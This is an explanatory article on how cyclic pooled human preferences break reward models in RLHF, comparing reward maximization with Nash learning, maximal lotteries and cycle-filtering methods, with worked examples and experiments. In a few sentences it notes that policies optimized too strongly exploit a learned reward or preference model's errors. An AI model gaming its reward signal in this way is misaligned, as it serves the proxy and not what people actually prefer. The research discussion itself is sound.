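# Should an AI trained on cyclic human preferences maximize a utility function?

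## How pooled judgments become cyclic, and why no reward can represent them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's opinions of their output. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these picks, use them to build a program that gives any answer a score, and then adjust the AI model until its answers score well. RLHF is a standard late stage of training language models. It suits tasks where most people can tell which of two answers is better, but hardly anyone could write down what makes an answer good.

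The score acts as a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Using one assumes that the pooled opinions rank the options in a single order, and they may not. A majority can prefer answer A to answer B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A, even when every individual is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in the 1780s. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call this a Condorcet cycle, and no list of scores can represent it. Machine-learning researchers disagree about whether an AI model trained on such opinions should maximize a score anyway, and their disagreement involves much older arguments about what makes preferences rational.

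### From comparisons to a reward

A prompt is the text a user types, and a response is the model's answer. A policy assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible responses.

In the usual method for collecting comparisons, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a labeler sees two responses and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Training commonly uses only which response the labeler preferred, not how strongly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and the team trained on all of them. A single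 ranking cannot contain a cycle, so any cycle in the data would have to come from combining several rankings.

To turn pairs into scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, the chance that a judge prefers y is

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward, a single number for each response. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves these chances unchanged. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs. Each pair's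 term is near zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and large when it scores far below.

Next comes the policy. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference model, usually the same language model before this stage. Training looks for the π that maximizes

(average of r(x, y) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL term is the average, over responses that π generates, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers want this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy optimized too strongly for its reward ends up exploiting its mistakes. If training finds the true maximum, π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). The smaller β is, the more probability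 the policy puts on whichever response has the highest reward. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but builds the same Bradley–Terry assumption into its loss.

### A cycle among consistent people

Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C, and the people whose opinions count fall into three groups.

| Share of people | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
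|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A > B > C | A | B | A |
| 35% | B > C > A | B | B | C |
| 25% | C > A > B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, 65–35 | B, 75–25 | C, 60–40 |

Everyone in the table has consistent preferences, but the pooled preferences in the bottom row form a cycle. The margins (the share who prefer one option minus the share who prefer the other) are 30, 50 and 20 points, so none of the majorities is narrow. No option is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that a majority prefers to each of the others in head-to-head comparisons.

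No score can reproduce these majorities, and the proof takes two lines:

A reward function r that matches the pooled judgments must satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). Together these imply r(A) > r(A), which is impossible.

Bradley–Terry is even harder to satisfy, since the rewards must match the percentages as well as the winners. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) express the failure as a sum in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The reward gaps around the triangle, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), always add up to zero. To fit the table, they would have to equal the log odds log(65/35), log(75/25) and log(60/40), or roughly 0.62, 1.10 and 0.41, which add up to about 2.1 instead of zero. Bradley–Terry can fail this test even without a cycle. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the formula requires 69% to prefer A to C, but the real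 percentage may differ.

A different formula might repair that milder failure, but it could not repair a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward score one response above another, by any amount, whenever a majority prefers it. They prove that, if no pair ties, such a reward exists exactly when the responses contain no Condorcet cycle. The two-line argument above shows that a cycle rules out such a reward. If there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others. Otherwise, one could keep moving from each response to another that beats it and, because there are finitely many, eventually return to an earlier one. Ranking the unbeaten response first and repeating the argument on the rest puts all the responses in order, and giving higher-ranked responses higher scores produces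 the required reward.

Liu and colleagues also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. In a cycle of four or more responses, comparing one response with the response two places further on either completes a cycle of three or leaves a shorter cycle, on which the same step can be repeated. Three responses are therefore enough to study the problem, though how often such cycles occur in real feedback is disputed.

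Training can still run on cyclic preferences, because the fitting step returns the scores with the smallest loss for any data. When the three pairs in the table are sampled equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict that 48% prefer A to B, 58% prefer B to C and 43% prefer C to A. These rewards rank the responses B, A, C, which contradicts two of the three majorities, while the order A, B, C would contradict only one.

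This odd result follows from a property that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) derive in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the smallest loss, each response's average predicted support equals its average actual support. B has the highest average, at 55%, against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C, so it gets the highest reward. B's reward is only about 0.07 higher than A's, but Halpern and colleagues point out that policy training can magnify small errors, and here it would. With β at 0.02, the fully trained policy raises the odds of B against A to about 29 times those of the reference model, even though 65% of people prefer A to B.

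A bigger reward model does not help either. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into two parts, one from failing to tell different responses apart and one from disagreement that no score can fit. As the network learns to distinguish more responses, the first part shrinks, but the guaranteed minimum for the second rises because there are more comparisons to satisfy at once. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest when the network distinguished responses at an intermediate level of detail.

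*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem from game theory that any set of pairwise log-odds splits in exactly one way into differences between scores and a purely cyclic remainder. In the example, the score differences are only 0.09 for B over A, 0.30 for A over C and 0.39 for B over C. The cyclic part adds 0.71 at every step around the cycle, so a reward model discards most of what these people's judgments could tell a developer.

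### Where cycles come from

The cycle in the table comes from disagreement between people, and it would remain even if each person had a numerical score for every response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) construct such a case in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. One judge scores three responses 2, 1 and 3, another scores them 4, 6 and 5, and the last scores them 9, 8 and 7. Each judge always prefers the response they scored higher. Their pooled preferences form a cycle, because two of the three judges prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

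A single person can also have cyclic preferences when weighing several criteria. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 who is choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He chooses the more prestigious job unless the difference in pay is large, so he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a similar case with cars, in which speed matters most in one comparison, safety in the next and beauty in the last. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise explains that cycles arise in feedback on language models because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

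A single labeler's preferences can form a cycle exactly as majority votes do in Condorcet's paradox, with criteria in place of voters. Suppose a labeler compares two responses at a time on accuracy, brevity and tone, and picks the one that wins on at least two. If the order from best to worst is A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on tone, the labeler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

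Labeling errors can also produce cycles. Labelers misread, get tired, and face pairs so alike that the choice is close to a coin toss. If three responses are equally good and one coin toss decides each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears by chance a quarter of the time. Collecting more labels fixes this kind of cycle, provided the errors are independent and unbiased. It does not remove the cycle in the table, which only becomes clearer as the sample grows.

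Ordinary feedback data rarely show which of these is at work. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That figure would arise if they all shared one view and mislabeled about 16% of pairs at random, or if nobody made mistakes and a fixed 16% held the opposite view on everything. The percentages in the table are ambiguous too, because identical people, each with the same wavering and circular taste, could also produce them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone are not enough to recover the mix of tastes among labelers, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers normally treat labelers as interchangeable and conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared truth.

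### What maximizing a utility function requires

To match majority preferences, a reward only has to rank responses in the right order. But a policy is a gamble over responses, so which policy has the highest average reward also depends on the sizes of the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two fifty-fifty gambles, one between options scored 2 and 4 and the other between options scored 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

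In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such averages make sense. Their theorem assumes that an agent's preferences over gambles meet four conditions, called the expected utility axioms. Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z. Continuity means that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it is indifferent between Y and some mixture of X and Z. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into both X and Y, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

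An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks gambles by the average of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Continuity makes it possible to measure utilities. For example, if an agent is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of X and a 1/4 chance of Z, then Y's utility is three-quarters of the way from Z's to X's.

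A policy maximizes a utility function if responses can be assigned fixed numbers such that no other available policy has a higher average. The network does not have to store or compute those numbers. Such a policy does not need to randomize, because an average of several utilities cannot exceed the largest of them. The KL penalty depends on the whole distribution, so a policy trained under it spreads its answers even when one response has the highest reward. As the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches a plain maximizer.

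The majority preference in the example is complete, because it covers every pair, but it is not transitive. The classic warning against intransitive preferences in an individual is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent prefers to make at each step but that leaves it where it started, only poorer. But a majority preference is a tally of many people's choices, and the developer still has to decide what a model trained on it should do.

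A developer can keep the cycle by learning a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first, and then training a randomized policy that no other policy beats on average (a maximal lottery). The developer can instead treat the cycle as noise, fit the best single score and maximize it. A third option is to resolve the cycle before training the policy, by finding out who was judging and by what criterion, and then settling the conflict.

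## The case for keeping the cycle and training a randomized policy

Researchers who would keep the cycle regard it as part of what people want, and object to reward models because these models discard it. Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, developed a way to train language models without reward models. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this approach as a different definition of alignment, in which a policy is aligned if people prefer it at least half the time when it is compared with any alternative, whether or not it maximizes a hidden utility function.

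Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, criticize reward models with a simple example in which half the raters prefer one response and half prefer another. Because the sample is finite, the reward model will probably score one response slightly higher. A policy that maximizes the reward will then give that response nearly every time, so half the raters will rarely get the response they prefer, only because of sampling error.

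A preference model doesn't have to rank the responses. Munos and colleagues built theirs by training a language model to read a text and two summaries of it and output a number between 0 and 1 that matches human choices. They also point out that when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the data exactly, the reward it gives a response depends on the other responses in the sample. In the A/B/C example, B got the highest reward when the three responses appeared equally often. If B appears twice as often as each of the others, A gets the highest reward instead, because most people prefer A to B. A preference model only has to learn shares such as the 65% of people who prefer A to B, and these don't depend on how often each response appears.

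### A game between two policies

For a single prompt, let P(π beats π′) be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response drawn from π to a response drawn from π′. Munos and colleagues look for the policy π that achieves

max over π of (min over π′ of P(π beats π′)).

The inner part gives π's lowest win rate against any rival. The outer part selects the policy for which this win rate is highest, called the minimax policy.

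The formula describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to get the higher win rate. Neither can guarantee more than 50%, because the other can always copy their policy and tie. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy guarantees 50%. If both players use such a policy, neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, so Munos and colleagues named their method Nash learning from human feedback. When there are few responses, a policy is easy to check by testing it against each one. Its win rate against a rival that randomizes is an average of its win rates against the responses the rival might give, so if no single response beats it, no mixture does either.

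Voting theorists know these policies as maximal lotteries. Germain Kreweras proposed them in 1965, and Peter Fishburn, who also developed a utility theory that permits cyclic preferences, studied them in the 1980s. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues prove that the policy Nash learning is designed to find is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses pick one at random. They recommend maximal lotteries because of results from voting theory. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one meets a short list of reasonable conditions. But Brandl and Brandt showed in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets a version of those conditions adapted to lotteries.

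Maximal lotteries also resist clones, meaning that adding a copy of one option doesn't lower the probability of choosing any of the others. This matters because language models can phrase the same answer in dozens of ways, and Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies can distort a reward model. In the example above, extra copies of B gave A the top reward.

### Solving the three-response example

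Write a, b and c for the probabilities that a policy gives to A, B and C. A leads B by 30 points, B leads C by 50 and C leads A by 20, so A's average margin against the policy is 0.30b − 0.20c. The three margins are:

- A against the policy: 0.30b − 0.20c
- B against the policy: 0.50c − 0.30a
- C against the policy: 0.20a − 0.50b

If no response beats the policy, none of these is positive. The policy must also use all three responses. If it never gave C, A would beat it unless it always gave A, in which case C would beat it. The same reasoning rules out dropping A or B.

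Now weight the three margins by a, b and c and add them up. The total is the policy's margin against itself, which is zero. Three numbers that are never positive can have a weighted sum of zero, with positive weights, only if each of them is zero. So 0.30b = 0.20c, 0.50c = 0.30a and 0.20a = 0.50b, which gives

a : b : c = 0.50 : 0.20 : 0.30.

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets 50% because B beats C by 50 points, B gets 20% because C beats A by 20, and C gets 30% because A beats B by 30. (These margins happen to add up to 1. In other cases one divides by their sum.)

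The table gives the percentage of people who prefer each policy's response to A, B and C.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| Always B | 35% | 50% | 75% | 35% |
| Always C | 60% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The lottery ties with every policy. For example, its win rate against B is 0.5 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 50%. Someone who compared it only with B would therefore have no reason to prefer it, but the last column shows its advantage.

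How much that advantage matters depends on whether a developer should care about the worst rival, since no real opponent is choosing the policy that does the most damage. One reason to care is that a majority vote could replace any fixed response with another, while people choosing between the lottery and any fixed response would split evenly on average. But this holds only before the draw, because once the lottery has produced A, 60% of people would still rather have had C.

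### When one response takes everything

If one response is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other response, the minimax policy always gives it. A policy that sometimes gave another response would lose to the Condorcet winner, because it would tie when it gave the winner and lose when it gave anything else. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, the minimax policy randomizes whenever there is no Condorcet winner. When it randomizes, it uses at least three responses.

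If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the minimax policy always gives that response, even when the majorities are narrow and the other responses form a cycle. In a four-response example from Liu and colleagues, 51% of people prefer the first response to the second, 51% prefer the second to the third, and 54% prefer the third to the first. If these were the only responses, the minimax policy would give them with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. But majorities of 53%, 52% and 51% prefer the fourth response to the first, second and third respectively, so the policy always gives the fourth.

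Apart from exact ties and the effect of a KL penalty, the minimax policy randomizes only when there is a cycle, so disagreement alone isn't enough. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they present randomization as a way to preserve minority preferences, as do Swamy and colleagues when they say that it avoids making a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. If there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer the first, the policy always gives the first and the other 49% never get their choice. At an exact tie, every mixture of the two responses is unbeaten, including the policies that always give one of them. If sampling error turns the tie into 50.1% against 49.9%, the minimax policy always gives the slight favourite, just as a reward maximizer would.

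### Does the lottery change smoothly as opinions change?

Another advantage of the minimax policy, according to Munos and colleagues, is that it changes smoothly as the population changes, while a reward-maximizing policy can flip from one response to another. Their example has three types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 prefers the first to the third, and type 3 prefers the third to the second. If the types are equally common, the minimax policy gives each response a third of the time.

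Suppose type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two types 1/3 + ε/2 each. The first response gets the highest reward when ε is slightly above zero, and the second does when ε is slightly below zero, so a reward maximizer switches entirely from one response to the other as ε crosses zero. The minimax policy barely changes, because it gives the first and second responses probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and the third probability 1/3 − ε, which follows from the rule about margins.

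The smoothness depends on no margin coming near zero, as in that example. The A/B/C example is different. In it, 25% of people rank C first, A second and B third. Suppose these people switch one at a time to C > B > A. B still leads C by 50 points and C still leads A by 20, but A's lead over B shrinks.

| A's margin over B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 10 points | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
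| Just above zero | 71% | 29% | Almost 0% |
| Just below zero | 0% | 100% | 0% |

As people switch from preferring A to preferring B, the policy gives A more often, because A's lead over B directly affects only C's probability, which shrinks with that lead. Once 15% of the population has switched, A and B are tied, and every mixture of the two that gives A at most 5/7 of the time is unbeaten. If one more person switches, B becomes a Condorcet winner and A's probability drops from about 71% to zero.

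Here the reward maximizer is the steady one. It gives B throughout, because B's average support is the highest from the start and keeps rising. So either method can jump, depending on how opinion is shifting. A KL penalty smooths both. Munos and colleagues prove that their game with a KL penalty has exactly one equilibrium. A unique equilibrium cannot jump when preferences change gradually, but it can still move very fast, and the smaller the penalty's weight, the closer it can come to jumping.

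### Training by self-play

One can solve the game on paper when there are only three responses, but a language model can produce far too many for that, so developers have to approximate the solution by training. At each step in Munos and colleagues' method, the current policy writes one response to a prompt and an opponent writes another. The preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the policy's response. Training subtracts one half and a KL term from this estimate, then makes the response more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

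Training two policies against each other takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy can play both sides instead. Because the game is symmetric, two copies that start out identical and use the same learning rule receive the same feedback at every step, so they stay identical and one is redundant. Their algorithm, self-play preference optimization, samples several responses from the policy, compares them with one another, and uses each response's share of wins as its reward, so the reward changes whenever the policy does.

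This can make the policy cycle. In the A/B/C example, when the policy mostly gives A, C wins most often, so training shifts probability towards C. Then B wins most often, and then A again. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee allows for this because it applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. It holds for any no-regret learning rule, meaning one whose average shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight shrinks to zero. Using that average would mean keeping every past version of the model and picking one at random for each answer. The practical version of their algorithm instead returns the single version that scores best on validation data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

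Munos and colleagues wanted the last version of the policy to be the right one. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent that blends the current policy π with the reference model π₀. The opponent's probability of giving a response y is proportional to

π(y)^(1 − α) × π₀(y)^α.

The policy plays against itself when α is 0 and against the frozen reference model when α is 1. At each step, Nash-MD starts from the blend and shifts probability towards the responses that do well against it. The constant pull towards the reference model damps the circling. For the game with a KL penalty of weight β, Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). The final policy therefore converges to the equilibrium, so there is no need to store the earlier ones.

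This result is weaker in practice because the proof assumes that every step updates a complete table of probabilities exactly, whereas a neural network takes approximate steps. The bound is also loose. Munos and colleagues set β to 0.008 and trained for 10,000 steps in their experiments, which makes the bound about 12.5. In the A/B/C example, a bound of that size would still allow a final policy that gives A only once in a billion answers. Researchers have since developed other algorithms, which Cai and colleagues sort by whether the guarantee covers the average policy or the last one.

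The penalty also changes which policy is best, even when there is no cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three responses fit the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, but the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second, a restriction that a strong KL penalty can nearly impose. Giving the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third yields an average reward of 0.73, while always giving the third yields 0.69. Yet people prefer the third response to that mixture 50.5% of the time. This can happen because a very high reward can raise the average a lot, but no response can win more than 100% of its comparisons. Choosing Nash learning therefore means choosing to maximize win rate rather than average reward, as well as deciding how to handle cycles.

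### What the experiments found

When researchers build a cycle into the data, these methods do roughly what the theory predicts. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour out of red, green and blue, using 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population. When the population had three equal groups whose preferences formed a cycle, self-play preference optimization produced a model that named each colour about a third of the time. Standard RLHF produced a model that always named green, although the population as a whole did not favour green.

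In another run, two in five people ranked red first, green second and blue third, while the other three ranked blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the other colours. The self-play model nearly always output blue, but the RLHF model output red. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue, although everyone's preference between red and blue was unchanged.

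Swamy and colleagues also simulated three groups choosing among three options, in varying proportions. Their algorithm came very close to the exact minimax policy each time, while the reward-based one always settled on a single option. They then tested a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The rule for comparing two runs made every direction lose to the directions just ahead of it around the circle, and favoured ending farther from the centre. No direction is best under this rule, so a minimax policy should spread its runs evenly around a circle. The robot did this only on average over training. Its end point kept circling at a radius of about 10 as training went on, so the last policy differed from the average one.

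Real text is a harder test because nobody knows in advance whether the preferences contain a cycle. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a preference model fitted to 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model matched human raters' choices on about 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They had PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies.

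| Opponent during training | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| The policy itself (α = 0) | 48.9% |
| Blend, α = 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Blend, α = 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Blend, α = 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Frozen reference model (α = 1) | 14.8% |

The policy with α at 0.125 beat all 13 others. The policy trained against the frozen reference model did badly, and Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's errors about that one opponent. They don't claim to have shown that Nash learning is better than RLHF, since the two relied on different learned judges. A slightly more accurate preference model could produce better summaries even if the data contained no cycles.

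The same doubt applies to the newest results. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) skip training and solve the game each time the model answers. Their algorithm, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses from an ordinary model, has a preference model compare every pair, computes the maximal lottery over the N responses, and samples one from it. They tested it with N = 64 on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A language model compared its answers with reference answers, and draws counted as half a win.

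| Dataset | Ordinary model | Best-of-Nash | Highest Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 45.7% |

Best-of-Nash also did better than Nash-MD on HelpSteer2 with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The untrained model scored 34.2%, Nash-MD training raised that to 41.5%, and Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% without training.

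Hosseini and colleagues prove that the most any rival could gain against Best-of-Nash is proportional to the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of how well the ordinary model covers the possible responses. They also prove that no algorithm of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor. But their coverage measure equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response, and N has to be larger than that. The guarantee is useful for a choice among a few dozen responses, but for open-ended text the required N is astronomically large.

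The last column of the table matters most for the argument about cycles. It shows results for a simpler method, which uses the same preference model and the same 64 responses but picks the response with the highest Borda score, its average support against the others. This method relies on a single ranking, with no lottery, and came within one to three points of Best-of-Nash. With 100 prompts per dataset, gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

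Hosseini and colleagues looked into why the two methods were so close. In 73.8% of the samples of 64 responses, the response with the highest Borda score was also a Condorcet winner, so the lottery chose it with 100% probability and both methods returned the same answer. They argue that this reflects the data and doesn't make the lottery redundant. Any advantage it has must come from the other 26.2% of samples, where the response with the highest Borda score may lose to a rival.

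## The case for treating cycles as noise

A sceptic can explain those other samples without assuming that anyone's preferences are cyclic. The preference model makes 2,016 predictions to compare 64 responses with one another, and a single wrong prediction can make the best response lose to a rival. On this view, judges share one ranking and sometimes misreport it, so a cycle indicates a mistake that the developer should remove before training the policy.

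The argument is most convincing when questions have right answers. If response A contains a correct proof and response C a wrong one, a label that puts C above A is an error, however many people made it. Much feedback concerns questions like this. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons to train the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and they estimate that about three-quarters of the comparisons are objective.

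### How one ranking plus error produces cycles

Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C but the responses are close, so a judge prefers A to B 55% of the time, B to C 55% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. These rates fit the Bradley–Terry model almost exactly. Several judges compare each pair, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. Write p for the chance that the majority is right about A and B, which is also its chance of being right about B and C, and q for the chance that it is right about A and C. A cycle appears if the majority gets both close pairs right and the other wrong, or both close pairs wrong and the other right:

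P(cycle) = p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)²q.

| Judges per pair | p | q | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 24.3% |
| 5 | 59% | 68% | 22.5% |
| 25 | 69% | 85% | 15.3% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% | 3.9% |

When responses are similar and each pair has one judge, a cycle is almost as likely as if the judges had tossed coins, and five judges per pair hardly change that. So in a dataset with only one judgment per pair, such a cycle is weak evidence of anything. In the A/B/C population from earlier, whose cycle is real, adding judges instead raises the chance of seeing a cycle, from 33% with one judge per pair to about 98% with 101.

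Cycles are much rarer when the responses differ clearly. If the true preference rates for the three pairs are 75%, 75% and 90%, using one judge per pair produces a cycle 11% of the time, and using a majority vote of five judges per pair produces one less than 2% of the time.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) extends this to long rankings. In its model, each response scores a fixed amount above the next, and Bradley–Terry gives the win rates. If neighbours win 55–45, as in the example, a response beats one ten places below it 88% of the time and one twenty places below it 98% of the time. A cycle among three responses requires either an upset between the top and bottom ones or upsets in both of the closer pairs. Both become exponentially less likely as the three spread out, so nearly all cycles occur among close neighbours. With n responses, the expected number of cycles grows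 in proportion to n, while the number of possible triples grows as n³, so the share of triples that are cyclic shrinks as 1/n².

Pokharel and colleagues had three small language models rank homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, which they interpreted as a departure from the model. Their test would almost certainly have given this result whatever produced the cycles, because they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same set, and a random subset has on average the same share of cyclic triples as the whole.

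The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed in 1940 to measure a judge's reliability by counting cycles. Their coefficient is 1 for a judge with no cycles and, when there are many items to compare, about 0 for one who answers by coin toss. A high score doesn't prove that a judge is good, though. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, a judge could put the cases in a random order, answer every comparison by that order, and produce no cycles.

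### Judges who change their answers

Many of the labels developers use now come from language models. Developers can easily test how reliable these models are by asking the same question with the two answers swapped, since a verdict that depends on the order is weak evidence about the answers themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports this test on 1,120 pairs. Meta's small Llama3-8B-Instruct model gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of them, Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B on 44%, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25%.

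Some cycles arise because a judge's verdict depends on the order in which it sees the two answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that asking in both orders reduced cyclic verdicts by 17% to 44% for stronger judges. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes a refinement that also reduces cycles by combining the judge's probabilities from the two orders. Better judges produce fewer cycles too. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o was more consistent than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

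These results support the view that many cycles come from judges' errors, but those errors are partly due to a systematic bias, which asking again in the same order will not average out. This bias does not explain every cycle, since Xu and colleagues still found cycles with GPT-4-Turbo on instructions where its verdicts did not depend on the order. Asking judges to reason step by step made them less sensitive to order but more prone to cycles.

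### Filtering cycles out of the graph

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on the noise argument. For each prompt, the method works as follows.

1. The model in training writes several responses, and a language model judges every pair. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the better response to the worse one. A tie produces no arrow.
2. An algorithm arranges the responses in a single order. It puts any response without losses at the front and any response without wins at the back, then sets them aside and repeats. If a cycle leaves no such response, it takes the one with the most wins minus losses.
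3. The algorithm deletes every arrow that runs against this order.
4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows. After rescaling the rewards within the group, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy on them.

The method relies on wrong verdicts belonging to more cycles than right ones. Suppose each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the judge wrongly puts the worst of ten responses above the best. Each of the other eight responses completes a cycle with those two if the judge correctly puts it below the best and above the worst, which has probability p². A correct verdict forms a cycle with a given third response with probability at most p(1 − p), because at least one of the other two verdicts in the cycle must be wrong. If p is 80%, these probabilities are 64% and at most 16%, so the wrong verdict belongs on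 average to at least four times as many cycles as a correct one.

This reasoning fails when a judge swaps two responses that are adjacent in the ranking. No response lies between them, so the wrong verdict belongs to no more cycles on average than the right one would have. The calculation also uses the same error rate at every distance in the ranking, whereas under Bradley–Terry most errors involve responses of similar quality. The filter therefore catches gross mistakes well but does poorly on the near-ties that produce most cycles, though getting a near-tie wrong does little harm.

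Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on simulated verdicts about 8 to 12 responses, with p between 70% and 90%. Errors made up 85% of the arrows it deleted, compared with 20% of arrows picked at random. The figure was 76% with only eight responses. The simulation assumes a true ranking, so it shows that the filter finds random errors when they are the only cause of cycles.

They then trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model, on 1,000 user queries and scored it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Each trained model's score is an average over five training runs, and scores typically varied by about a point between runs.

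| How verdicts become rewards | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 |
| Share of comparisons won, cycles left in | 51.6 |
| Delete random arrows from cycles | 51.6 |
| Reverse random arrows in cycles | 51.0 |
| HodgeRank (best-fitting single scores) | 52.5 |
| Graph filter | 52.9 |

The filter scored highest, but much of its lead could be chance. It beat leaving the cycles in by 1.3 points, which is only about twice the standard error. When a judge compares every pair, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so after rescaling they should match the plain win shares except where the judge declared ties. The two methods still finished 0.9 points apart, which is another reason for caution.

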